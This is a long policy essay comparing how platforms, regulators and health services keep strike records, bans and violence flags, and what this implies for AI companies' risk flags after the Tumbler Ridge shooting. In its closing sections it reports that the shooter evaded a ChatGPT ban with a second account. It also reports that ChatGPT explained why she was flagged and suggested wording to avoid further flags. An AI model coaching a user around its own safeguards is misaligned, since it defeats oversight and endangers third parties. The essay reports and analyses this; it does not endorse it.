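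Meta keeps strikes on record for longer but punishes them less. All strikes expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. For most violations on Facebook, Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists a warning for the first strike and limits on particular features for the second to sixth. Seven strikes lead to a one-day ban on posting, which rises to 30 days at ten or more. Meta disables the accounts of people who keep breaking the rules after that.

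These systems treat a persistent minor offender differently. Someone who earned a strike every 46 days would never reach a third active strike on YouTube, but on Facebook they would have eight within 11 months, enough for a three-day posting ban. YouTube might still act, because it can also close a channel for repeated violations. But a short memory is better at catching bursts of abuse than slow campaigns, and Anthropic's 30-day window has the same weakness.

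When a strike expires, it stops counting towards penalties, but neither company promises in its strike rules to delete the record. An expired strike does the user much less harm than an active one, though someone could still leak the record, subpoena it or find a new use for it.

Meta also doesn't count strikes for most violating posts that are more than 90 days old, or for more severe ones that are more than four years old. AI companies could adopt a similar rule, so that a company running an improved filter over its stored chats wouldn't penalise Marta now for a minor remark she made last year.

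Users can clear some strikes early. Meta removes a strike after a successful appeal, and once every 12 months it lets people remove a first, less serious strike by completing a short exercise. Between 12 January and 10 April 2025, more than 2.6 million Facebook users started the exercise and more than 2.1 million finished it, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025). Nearly half of the Facebook users who answered a survey during the exercise said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. People who want a strike removed have a reason to choose an innocent explanation, but the answers still suggest that a first strike is often poor evidence of bad intent.

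Counting strikes works badly when someone makes a single very serious threat. In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on an Instagram account that had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. The account had too few strikes for Meta to disable it automatically, according to the Board's *Public Comments Portal*, but Meta can also ban people case by case. The Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) upheld the permanent ban but raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. A case-by-case decision can respond to a threat that a strike count would miss, but it is harder for users to predict.

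### What a ban leaves behind

YouTube forbids restricted users from using another channel to get around the restriction, and may close all their channels if they try. Twitter kept an email address and phone number to recognise a banned user, and the social app in the Finnish case kept a hashed device identifier for 18 months. Banned users also return to AI services, as the second ChatGPT account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows.

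Vinted, a Lithuanian marketplace for second-hand clothes, kept far more data for a far shorter time. In March 2022, a user asked it to erase his data after it had blocked two of his accounts within six weeks. Vinted refused the same day. It listed 51 items of data that it kept on blocked users, and said it needed all of them for three months to stop those users from registering again.

Lithuania's data protection regulator, the Valstybinė duomenų apsaugos inspekcija (2026), agreed that Vinted didn't have to erase the man's data. It accepted that the company needed the data to enforce the block and to defend itself if he disputed a payment. But it didn't explain why each of the 51 entries was necessary, even though the social app had managed with a hash and a short file. The decision therefore better supports keeping some data for three months than keeping everything.

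The regulator did fault Vinted's explanation. Vinted had told the man that his request didn't meet the requirements of Article 17, as if he had to prove that one of the six grounds applied. The regulator said checking the grounds was the company's job. Vinted had also mentioned only the block, although it was using his data for three other purposes, including customer service and possible payment disputes. A user who learns the other reasons only after complaining can't properly decide whether to complain. Vinted received no new penalty because the regulator had already fined it for the same practices.

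### Vinted's fine and its secret blocks

That fine, of €2,385,276, came in July 2024 after complaints from users in France and Poland. The State Data Protection Inspectorate's *A company operating an online second-hand clothing trading and exchange platform* (2024) gives three reasons: Vinted had handled erasure requests badly, couldn't show what it had done about a request for access to data, and had secretly blocked some users.

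Vinted called the last practice shadow blocking. Lithuania's highest administrative court, the Lietuvos vyriausiasis administracinis teismas (2025), describes how it worked. Shadow-blocked users could still log in and see their own items, comments and private messages, but users who weren't blocked couldn't see these. Shadow-blocked users could also see one another's content, which made the block harder to notice. Vinted limited what they could buy and monitored visits to the site so that it could block their other accounts. It hoped that they would get little attention and leave. After at most 30 days, Vinted blocked them fully and only then told them they were blocked, but it didn't mention the earlier shadow block.

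One of these users was a French woman who had made three sales. In January 2021 she asked Vinted to delete her blocked account because she saw no point in leaving her bank details on a site she couldn't use. Vinted replied that she hadn't named any of the grounds in Article 17. Vinted revealed the shadow block to the regulator in July 2022.

The regulator found that Vinted had no valid legal basis for using her data in this way. She couldn't reasonably have expected it, Vinted could have protected the platform in less intrusive ways, and the effect on her was disproportionate. Vinted's privacy policy mentioned blocking in general but not secret blocking.

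As with banks' secret reports, not warning the suspect can be useful, because a scammer who doesn't know about the block may waste a month sending messages nobody sees. The GDPR also has a narrow exception that lets a company withhold certain information if providing it would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. But an honest seller blocked by mistake also loses a month, and can't appeal a block they don't know about. An AI company that secretly gave Marta vaguer answers because of a risk flag would face the same objection.

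Another complaint shows that deleting data too early can also hurt users. A man said he had asked Vinted for a copy of his data in January 2021 and got no answer. When the regulator asked Vinted about this in April 2023, the company had already deleted his account and his messages to customer service on schedule, so it couldn't show whether it had replied. Vinted argued that it had no reason to keep evidence about the access request because the regulator's earlier questions had been about erasure.

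Vinted challenged the regulator's decisions in court and lost the initial case in May 2025. It told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that it no longer used the blocking measures at issue (*Vinted improperly handled personal data, Lithuanian court rules*, 2025). The company appealed, and on 12 November 2025 the higher court referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The case is a model for 54 similar ones, according to the Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania's *In a model case concerning the processing of personal data by “Vinted”* (2026).

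Three of the questions matter for AI companies:

- When a company refuses to erase data, does it have to tell the person every purpose for which it will keep using the data?
- Can shadow blocking be lawful if the company doesn't tell the person about it individually?
- Must a company keep everything it has on someone who complains until the regulator finishes, even data unrelated to the complaint?

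The Lithuanian court has paused the case until the Court of Justice answers. Vinted is challenging the fine in separate proceedings, which the lower court paused until the main case ends. The 2024 decision is therefore a serious warning about secret records, but not yet settled law.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Since February 2024, a second EU law has applied in full to platforms' treatment of rule-breakers. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform has to warn them first, and the suspension must last for a reasonable period. It must decide each case on its facts, considering at least:

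- how many manifestly illegal items the user posted in a given period
- what share of everything they posted these items made up
- how serious the misuse was, including the type of content and its consequences
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

The platform must also suspend its handling of reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. It has to explain its suspension policy in its terms of service, with examples of what it takes into account and how long suspensions last.

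A platform can't apply the first two factors without counting, so Article 23 effectively requires it to remember some violations even if the user deletes the posts. The second factor also protects heavy users, because five illegal posts out of ten suggest something very different from five out of 50,000. An AI company that stores only the number of flags on Marta's account couldn't tell these cases apart, and she would look worse every year just because she uses the assistant a lot.

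Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give clear and specific reasons when they suspend an account or make someone's content less visible because it is illegal or breaks their terms. Shadow blocking like Vinted's would now usually violate this rule as well. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't fully automate its decision. Users can also go to a certified outside body or to court. The platform will normally need to keep the content for those six months to handle complaints fairly.

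These rules cover services that publish users' content. Marta's conversations with ChatGPT are private, so Article 23 probably doesn't apply to them. It could apply to a service where users publish characters or chats.

The DSA doesn't override the GDPR. The EDPB (2025) explained in its consultation draft of guidance on how the two laws fit together that suspending an account under Article 23 of the DSA leaves the user's GDPR rights intact. A suspended user can therefore still ask to see or erase their data, and the platform needs a valid reason to refuse. The EDPB (2026) reported that companies commenting on the draft welcomed its confirmation that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for voluntary searches for illegal content.

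In the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts that platforms' duty to protect minors under the DSA can justify processing personal data. But it considers that platforms shouldn't permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of that duty alone. The same reasoning applies to risk flags, since a company may need to make a safety check without needing to keep the result forever.

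### Records that several companies share

A person banned from one service can move to another. To prevent this, companies have shared records most extensively in cases of child sexual abuse.

The oldest method uses hashes of known illegal images. Each hash is a short code that software computes from an image, designed to stay nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collect these hashes and share them with companies, which compare them with the hashes of new uploads. The companies can recognise an image without storing it or knowing who uploaded it before.

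A hash list is mostly a record of images rather than people, so a user's deletion request is largely irrelevant to it. Threats have no good equivalent, because a line that is threatening in a message can be harmless in a novel, whereas an abuse image is illegal whoever uploads it.

Lantern, a programme that the industry group Tech Coalition announced in 2023, goes further because its members share information that can point to particular people. They exchange signals such as email addresses, usernames, image hashes and words that abusers use when grooming children. A signal is only a clue, so each company must investigate its own users and decide under its own rules whether to act. In a pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses that helped Meta find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

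The requirement to investigate separately is essential, because otherwise one company's mistake could shut someone out of many services. It resembles Cifas's rule that an intelligence report can't be the reason for a refusal. Sharing also makes deletion harder. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that erases data must tell the organisations it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But those organisations may have built their own records from the signal by then.

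US law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the contents of the report for one year. In 2024, Congress extended this period from 90 days, which gives police more time to request the evidence. Providers may keep the material longer to help prevent child sexual exploitation.

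This duty to preserve evidence is probably the easiest exemption to defend. The law specifies the harm, the event that triggers preservation, the organisation that receives the report and the minimum retention period, and it doesn't require companies to search everyone's messages. Few other safety records have all of these features, so companies that cite child protection to justify a general exception for "safety" are relying on an unusually clear case.

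### Do bans and strikes reduce abuse?

The evidence that penalties can change behaviour is fairly good, but it says little about how long a platform should remember them.

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful communities, using more than 100 million posts and comments. It compared the communities' members with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the communities they moved to.

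Reddit had closed the forums where these people met, though, rather than banning them individually. The study also measured hate speech with a list of words and couldn't follow the people who left Reddit, some of whom may have become worse elsewhere.

Warnings alone can have a smaller effect. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim and colleagues identified about 4,300 Twitter users who had used hateful language and followed an account that Twitter had suspended. They publicly warned a random subset of these users that their accounts could be suspended next. The warnings reduced the share of hateful tweets by up to 10% over the following week. Random assignment makes this strong evidence of a short-term effect, but the messages came from researchers rather than Twitter.

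When Meta softened its penalties in 2023, its vice president of content policy said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that explaining why it had removed a post was "shown to be more effective at preventing re-offending" than quickly restricting the user. Meta's later report on its training exercise gives the number of people who completed it, but not how many of them broke the rules again.

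People who return under new accounts are harder to study. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) collected 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned user's old account and a new one. The pairs include only users whom Wikipedia caught, so they can't show how many banned users come back. The new accounts often resembled the old ones in username, pages edited and writing style. Platforms could use such similarities to catch people who have changed their email address and phone number. But they would have to keep much more data about everyone they banned, including samples of their writing, and Boozt lost its case partly because it had analysed a customer's behaviour over time.

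None of these studies compares different retention periods. A platform could do so quite easily by randomly letting some minor strikes expire after 90 days and others after a year, and counting new violations in both groups. The same test would be riskier for bans after serious threats, because it would let some dangerous people back in early. For those records, the platform could instead measure how soon banned users try to return, which would help it decide how long to keep their identifiers.

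## Clinical records that patients cannot delete

Medical records usually outlast strikes and fraud markers, and the patient can't delete them. Suppose Marta tells her GP that the drilling upstairs has kept her awake for a week and that she feels like kicking the neighbour's door in. The GP writes this down, notes that she has never been violent and prescribes sleeping pills. If Marta later asks the practice to erase the entry, it will almost certainly refuse, though it should correct any mistakes and let her add her own account.

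### Correcting a record without erasing it

The main reason to keep the entry is Marta's own care. Another doctor may need to know what she took, whether it helped and why the GP prescribed it, and the noise upstairs is part of the explanation. Keeping it also makes the GP accountable. If the pills harmed her, the entry would be some of her best evidence, and a practice that could freely erase entries might erase the embarrassing ones.

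The law often requires providers to keep medical records. Welsh regulations from 2011 set minimum periods in a schedule titled *Period for which Medical Records must be Retained*. Providers must keep records of a child's treatment until the patient's 25th or 26th birthday, and the schedule has a separate entry for patients treated for mental disorder.

The GDPR's exceptions to erasure for legal obligations and public tasks allow for duties to keep clinical records. Its public health exception also helps a medical practice keep them, because it covers diagnosis and treatment by professionals bound by secrecy.

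Marta still has the right to rectification under Article 16. If the GP wrote that she had threatened her neighbour when she had only described a feeling, she can ask the practice to correct the entry. She can also add a statement to an incomplete entry, for instance that she was exhausted and never meant what she said. Providers usually keep even a mistaken diagnosis, with the correction beside it, because it explains the treatment the patient received.

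US federal law is similar. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, gives patients no right to have records erased, but they can ask a provider to amend a record. The provider has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days. It can refuse if the record is accurate and complete, or if another provider created it and is still available to amend it. The provider normally adds an accepted amendment alongside the original text.

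The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. If it denies a patient's request to change their record, the patient can appeal or file a "Statement of Disagreement" that becomes part of the record. The patient can also have the original request included with all future disclosures of the disputed information.

AI companies could easily copy this. A reviewer who opened a flag on Marta's remark would then also see her explanation. But it would help only if she knew about the flag and someone read her explanation before acting.

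### How long the NHS keeps records

England's public health service publishes minimum retention periods for records. According to NHS England's *Appendix II*, most begin when a record goes out of use, usually because the patient has been discharged or has died. If the record comes back into use, the period starts again.

| Record | Minimum period | Reason or condition given |
|---|---|---|
| Adult records with no period of their own | 8 years | None |
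| Dental records | 11 years | Time limits on legal claims |
| Mental health records | 20 years, or 10 after death | Possibly longer for people who were detained, if the case is ongoing or likely to recur |
| Long-term illness, or illness that may return | 20 years, or 10 after death | Continuing care |
| Cancer records | 30 years from diagnosis, or 8 after death | The cancer may return |
| Sexual assault referral centre records | 30 years, or 10 after death | Victims may be unable to bring a case until long afterwards |
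| GP records of living patients | Continual | None |

If Marta finished a course of therapy at 31, the NHS would keep the notes until she was at least 51. If she went back at 50 and finished at 51, it would keep them until she was at least 71. Anthropic keeps a classification score for seven years, which is short by comparison.

The long retention periods follow from what the records are for. Cifas keeps some weaker evidence for less time because it could do harm if wrong. The NHS keeps mental health records longer than most others, even though they are among the most sensitive, because knowing about an old episode can help a clinician treat a new one.

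The schedule does limit how long records can be kept. NHS England warns that sexual assault referral centres can't keep records indefinitely just because a victim might bring a case, since this may breach the UK GDPR. But staff must also review records before destroying them, and can keep them longer if there is a wider need, such as a public inquiry. NHS England's *Records Management Code of Practice* (2021) told organisations not to destroy records until the public inquiries into Covid-19 and infected blood had issued guidance. Without those records, the inquiries could lack the evidence they need to help patients whom the health service may have harmed.

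### Warnings about violent patients

The closest medical equivalent of a risk flag is a behavioural alert, which warns staff that a patient has been violent or threatening. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has one of the most developed systems. Its rules changed in November 2023, but the earlier ones, reprinted in its *Patient Record Flags (PRF) User Guide* (2019), describe the process in most detail.

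If Marta were a veteran and threatened a nurse, neither the nurse nor an angry doctor could flag her. A Disruptive Behavior Committee made that decision. A senior clinician experienced in assessing violence chaired the committee, which also had to include the VA police, a patient advocate and a union safety representative.

The committee first had to carry out a threat assessment. The suggested version covered past violence and recent pressures such as bereavement, debt or homelessness. It also listed facts in the patient's favour, such as many visits without trouble, and problems on the hospital's side, such as poor training or too few staff. Even after a serious incident, the committee could add a flag only if it concluded that the flag would probably reduce the risk of violence.

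A flag also had to describe the risk specifically and tell staff what to do about it, without "slanderous or inflammatory labels". The rules would probably have allowed "Threatened to hit a nurse in May; ask police to stand by" but not "abusive and dangerous". Staff couldn't use flags to mark outstanding arrest warrants or HIV status, and couldn't refuse someone care merely because of a flag. The VA wanted flags to be rare, because staff stop noticing warnings that appear all the time.

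The hospital had to review each flag at least every two years, and could review it sooner if the patient asked or the risk changed. The software reminded staff 60 days before the deadline. Removing a flag only made it inactive, and the software could still list inactive flags with their dates.

The current rules keep the two-year review and set two conditions for any flag, according to *Managing Risk and Care* (2025). Staff must need the information at the first moment of contact, and the risk must outweigh the loss of privacy. National flags now cover high suicide risk and patients who may go missing, as well as disruptive behaviour. The VA had about 20,000 active flags in November 2025 but no central figures on how often it removed them, so outsiders can't tell whether reviews regularly remove flags or just renew them.

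Inspectors have checked how the earlier rules worked in practice. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Management of Disruptive Patient Behavior at VA Medical Facilities* (2013) found significant delays in assigning flags, which may leave staff without a warning at the patient's next visit. The office's *Management of Disruptive and Violent Behavior in Veterans Health Administration Facilities* (2018) covered 1,025 records from 29 facilities. Staff had reviewed 92% of the older flags within two years. But for 27% of 347 new flags, there was no evidence that anyone had told the patient about the flag, and for 49%, there was no evidence that the patient had learned of the right to seek a change.

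The VA responded partly by notifying fewer patients. Some patients had become more aggressive after getting a letter and had turned on the person who signed it. The official in charge therefore discouraged routine letters, except to patients whose care the VA was restricting, for example by requiring a police escort. The inspectors agreed with this.

The danger to staff was real, but the VA could perhaps have sent letters in the committee's name instead of an individual's. AI companies have even less reason to copy the policy, since a user angered by an email usually can't find the reviewer.

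When the VA restricts a patient's care, the patient can appeal only afterwards. *Going Hostile*, a post on a veterans' advocacy site, objects that patients get no hearing before the decision. Federal rules don't let the VA ban disruptive patients from care altogether, so those who lose an appeal can still see a doctor, while a banned ChatGPT user has no guarantee of continued access.

### Do the warnings prevent violence?

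The VA's system grew out of a programme at its hospital in Portland, Oregon. *Managing Violent Patient Incidents* (Sparr, Drummond and Hamilton, 1988) describes how a committee there began tracking disruptive incidents and then added electronic flags for patients prone to violence. Drummond, Sparr and Gordon (1989) compared violence before and after the programme.

*Preventing Violence against Healthcare Workers in Hospital Settings*, a 2023 review, reports that incidents fell by 91.6% and visits by 42.2%. (The review attributes the visits to staff, but they were presumably made by patients.) If both figures describe the same patients, incidents per visit fell by about 85%, so fewer visits alone don't explain the drop.

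However, the study had no comparison group, which matters a lot when a hospital selects people just after they have behaved badly. If 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of a violent incident in any year, about 100 will have one this year, and the hospital will flag them. Only about ten of those 100 will have another next year, a fall of 90% even if the flags do nothing. Portland flagged people for assaults or repeated threats, so many of them were probably more dangerous than this example assumes. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it could explain a good part of it.

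Flags were also just one part of the programme. Relias Media's *‘Flagging’ disruptive patients reduces violence*, based on interviews with Drummond and a colleague in about 2002, describes warning letters by certified mail, staff training, police standing by and faster treatment for flagged patients in the emergency department. Any of these could have reduced violence. Shorter waits, for example, give patients in pain less reason to get angry. The fall in visits may also have harmed some patients, if they stayed away from care they needed.

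Drummond reported that flagged patients made 76 emergency visits in one quarter of 2002, with only two disruptive incidents. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the flags.

Later evidence suggests that flags are better at identifying risky patients than at making them less violent. *Hazard Flagging as a Risk Mitigation Strategy* examined 502 reports of violence against paramedics over 13 months. Supervisors flagged 99 of the cases, and the odds of violence at a later call were about six times as high for flagged cases. The supervisors evidently identified patients who were likely to be violent again. The flags didn't bring these patients' risk down to that of other patients, and the comparison can't show whether the flags reduced it at all.

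These flags could also attach to an address or phone number. A flag on an address might end up applying to the next tenant, much as a flag on Marta's account might be about her son.

Staff who use alerts have mixed views of them. Nurses interviewed for *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* found the alerts useful but didn't think they reduced violence, partly because managers often failed to follow up. Rehabilitation staff in Ontario, interviewed for *Rehabilitation professionals’ perspectives and experiences with the use of technologies*, considered their hospital's alerts ineffective.

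Predicting violence before any incident is harder still. One screening tool in the 2023 review identified 71% of violent patients and correctly cleared 94% of the others. If one patient in 100 became violent, only about 11% of the patients it flagged would do so. A hospital can accept that if it responds by posting a guard in the corridor, but an AI company would need a much lower rate of false alarms before it banned anyone.

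### Who gets flagged

Research on American hospitals has repeatedly found that staff flag Black patients more often than White ones. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) covered about 195,600 patients at three Philadelphia emergency departments, where any clinician could add a behavioral flag. Only 683 patients had one, at a rate of 4.0 per 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 per 1,000 White patients. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, sex and hospital, Black patients were about 2.5 times as likely as White patients to have a flag.

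The researchers didn't know who had placed each flag or why, so they couldn't separate bias from differences in what happened. Staff may also flag one shouting patient and calm another, and only the flag would appear in the record.

Of the 881 people with more than 18 visits in three years, 157 had a flag, about 50 times the overall rate. Many of them probably had more complex illnesses, but each visit was also another chance for a conflict or a misunderstanding. Heavy users of an AI assistant likewise have more chances to be flagged.

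Flagged patients also received fewer tests and medicines and more often left before seeing a clinician or against medical advice. Their reasons for coming may explain some of this, since almost 10% of flagged visits were in the least urgent category, compared with 3% of other visits. But the flags, which are meant to make care safer, may also have led to worse care.

Children's hospitals show a similar racial gap. *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Edwell, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found 236 flags in 55,865 hospital stays over nine years in San Francisco. After adjustment, Black children's stays were flagged at about twice the rate of White children's. A safety team decided on each flag, but the hospitals had no guidelines on what justified one or when to remove it.

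More than a third of the flags were on the records of babies under one. Many of these were probably about the parents, since babies can't threaten staff. Others may have been meant to protect the baby, because a third of all the flags marked cases where child protective services had intervened. Either way, a flag about an adult's behaviour could stay in a child's record.

The most direct evidence of unequal treatment comes from *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, a 2025 study of one children's emergency department. Staff there recorded answers to questions about the risk of aggression, and they labelled Black youths high-risk more often than White youths with similar recorded answers. Other clinical facts might explain some of the difference.

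Agarwal and colleagues suggest having a team approve each flag, removing it after later visits without trouble, and setting a time limit, such as one year. These precautions are sensible, though the study didn't test them. An AI company would find racial disparities harder to detect because it usually doesn't know its users' race. It could at least check whether its filters react differently to the same statement in different dialects.

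### Restricted parts of the record

Anyone who opens a patient's chart can see the VA's flags, and the VA wanted billing staff and travel clerks to see them too. This is a good reason to keep the flags short. By contrast, American law lets very few people read certain longer, more sensitive notes.

Under HIPAA, psychotherapy notes are a therapist's notes on what a patient said in counselling, if the therapist keeps them apart from the main record. They don't include prescriptions, test results or a summary of the diagnosis and treatment plan, so other clinicians can still see what they need. A therapist generally needs the patient's written permission to share the notes, even with another doctor treating the same patient. One exception is a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety. HIPAA also doesn't give patients a right to read or amend these notes, so patients lose some control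 over them despite the extra privacy.

A separate federal confidentiality rule, 42 CFR Part 2, covers drug and alcohol treatment programmes that receive federal assistance. These programmes generally need written consent to disclose a patient's records, and nobody can use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without consent or a court order. Without these protections, people might avoid treatment for fear of losing their children or going to prison. Since a 2024 revision, one consent can cover all future sharing for treatment, payment and health care operations.

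A medical emergency can override the need for consent. For example, if an unconscious patient may have taken methadone, the treatment programme can tell the hospital. The programme's staff must then immediately record who received the information, who disclosed it, when, and what the emergency was.

Many hospital record systems have a similar function, often called "break the glass". A doctor who normally can't open a restricted record can do so by giving a reason, and the system logs the access. This is better than locking out a doctor whose patient might die or letting every curious employee look. But it works only if someone checks the log, and a busy emergency department may produce more entries than anyone has time to read.

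The same division could suit AI records. If Marta had discussed suicide, a model answering her next question might need only one dated line about it. The conversation itself could stay closed unless a reviewer had a specific reason to open it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A GP writes down Marta's remark to treat her. She went to the practice for help and expects the doctor to take notes. An AI company flags the same remark mainly to protect other people or itself, and she may have typed it while asking for a recipe. The argument from continuity of care therefore supports keeping her medical notes, but not most risk flags.

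Clinicians also owe their patients duties that AI companies generally don't. A GP has to take reasonable care and keep what Marta says confidential, and can lose the licence to practise for seriously breaching these duties. A general-purpose chatbot has no such licence, and the company behind it hasn't examined her. A doctor worried by what she says about the door can ask what she means and see how she responds before writing anything down.

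OpenAI's safety summaries are closer to clinical notes, since ChatGPT uses them to respond more carefully to someone who may be in danger. A summary recording that Marta felt suicidal last week might help her for the same reason a GP's note would. But if her GP refuses to erase the note, she can get a copy, ask for corrections and add her own account, while OpenAI's published descriptions of the summaries don't promise her any of these.

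## The argument for an exemption

An AI company that keeps a record after the user deletes it is often trying to protect someone else. The argument for allowing this has four premises:

1. The warning signs of some serious harms appear only across several conversations.
2. People who intend harm would use deletion to hide those signs.
3. If a company keeps the history, someone can act on it in time.
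4. No less intrusive record would work as well.

An exemption prevents a particular harm only if all four premises are true in that case. If, purely for illustration, each premise were true in half of the cases where the earlier ones are, an exemption would help in one case out of 16. One weak premise can defeat the argument even if the other three are strong. For example, if nobody planning violence ever deleted a chat, exempting chats from deletion would prevent no violence.

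### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then attacked the local secondary school. She killed eight people in all and then herself, according to AP. The case tests the argument because OpenAI had flagged and banned her eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

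The shooter also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible. O'Leary wrote that they now account for users who may pose an imminent risk even if they never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised to get better at detecting returning users and to review its automated systems' thresholds.

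So far, there is no sign that deletion played any part in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Neither O'Leary nor *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), which describes what both accounts contained, mentions any deleted chats. Much of the history clearly survived, since Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine Mother Jones, reviewed "significant portions" of it. More may emerge from the coroner's inquest, which will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

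### Warning signs spread over months

The first premise has good support. Mother Jones (2026) describes a Finnish boy who stabbed three girls at his school after using ChatGPT for nearly four months to help him prepare. The man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when a campus building would be busiest. A student might ask the last question to avoid a queue, but it is much more worrying when read with the other two.

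Patterns like these can take longer to form than a short retention period lasts. If a company kept everything for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its strongest models, then on the day of the attack it would have had only about the last quarter of the Finnish boy's queries, unless an earlier query had triggered a flag.

But hindsight makes such patterns look clearer than they were. Many people mention despair, follow a murder trial and ask about opening hours without hurting anyone. A company also sees only what someone types into its product, so it can miss the worst signs and the innocent explanation.

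Tumbler Ridge supports this premise less than one might expect. OpenAI's system caught the first account without help from the second, and the chats worried some safety staff enough that they wanted to tell the police. But *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the shooter discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. A reviewer who had seen both accounts would have known that she went back to the subject after a ban, which is more worrying than either account alone.

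### Do people delete chats to hide their plans?

The evidence for the second premise is thin. In one documented case, the chief executive of the games company Krafton asked ChatGPT how to pressure a studio that Krafton had bought, during a dispute over an extra payment. He admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant logs, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (2026).

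eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) quotes a footnote in which the judge noted, "This particular chat was deleted". She still described ChatGPT's advice in detail, so the court had apparently obtained it some other way. The case shows that people do delete incriminating chats, but nobody was in physical danger, and the deletion didn't keep the plan secret.

In several violent cases, investigators had access to chatbot conversations. The Finnish boy had researched how to conceal evidence, but the authorities still found hundreds of his queries. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reports that Florida prosecutors cited questions a murder suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT, including how people would find out. Investigators also used chatbot conversations in a Los Angeles arson case and a Virginia murder trial.

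These examples can't show that concealment is rare, because a case in which someone deletes their chats and nobody recovers them never appears on such a list. Companies also keep many flagged chats after deletion, so a well-informed criminal has less reason to try deleting them.

The better-documented ways of avoiding detection are getting around bans and rewording requests, rather than deleting history. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and continue. In one recent case, someone did this and then sent threatening material written with a chatbot from at least ten email accounts. The Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly told ChatGPT on her second account what had happened to the first. According to Follman's reporting, ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged her and suggested how to word requests to avoid being flagged again.

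The premise is more convincing as a prediction of what would happen without an exemption. If OpenAI announced that deleting a chat also erased every flag and ban based on it, people who had broken the rules could easily start afresh. YouTube keeps strikes in place after users delete the videos for much the same reason. Even if few people abuse deletion now, more might do so if it cleared their record.

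How much an exemption would help then depends on who deletes their chats. The violence detector in the earlier example flagged 950 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. If half of the dangerous users and a tenth of the harmless ones later delete their chats, an exemption for every flag would preserve flags on 475 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless users for each dangerous one. If only a tenth of the dangerous users delete, the ratio rises to about 105 to one.

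If reviewers had already removed 99% of the false flags and none of the true ones, however, the exemption would preserve 475 flags on dangerous people and only about 100 on harmless people. The risk of concealment is therefore a much better argument for exempting confirmed violations than for exempting automated flags. Real reviewers would also dismiss some true flags by mistake.

### Keeping a record and acting on it

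OpenAI had the first account's chats in June 2025, and its reviewers had read them. A longer memory wouldn't have changed what they did next. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that some staff urged the company to alert the police, and that lawsuits over the shooting allege senior people overruled them. The third premise failed when the company decided whether to refer the case.

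It's also uncertain what the police would have done. They already knew the shooter. In 2023 they went to her home after she started a fire, and at one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them, though she didn't use those guns in the attack. A report from OpenAI might have prompted them to look again, or they might have filed it with earlier warnings. According to Mother Jones, it is difficult to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

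Other complaints against OpenAI also allege that it did too little after its systems flagged a user. In a stalking case covered in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged and deactivated the alleged stalker's account in August 2025. A judge later had to decide whether the account should stay blocked. Edelson, a law firm that sues OpenAI, alleges in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that the company's monitoring repeatedly flagged messages from Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, and that no meaningful intervention followed.

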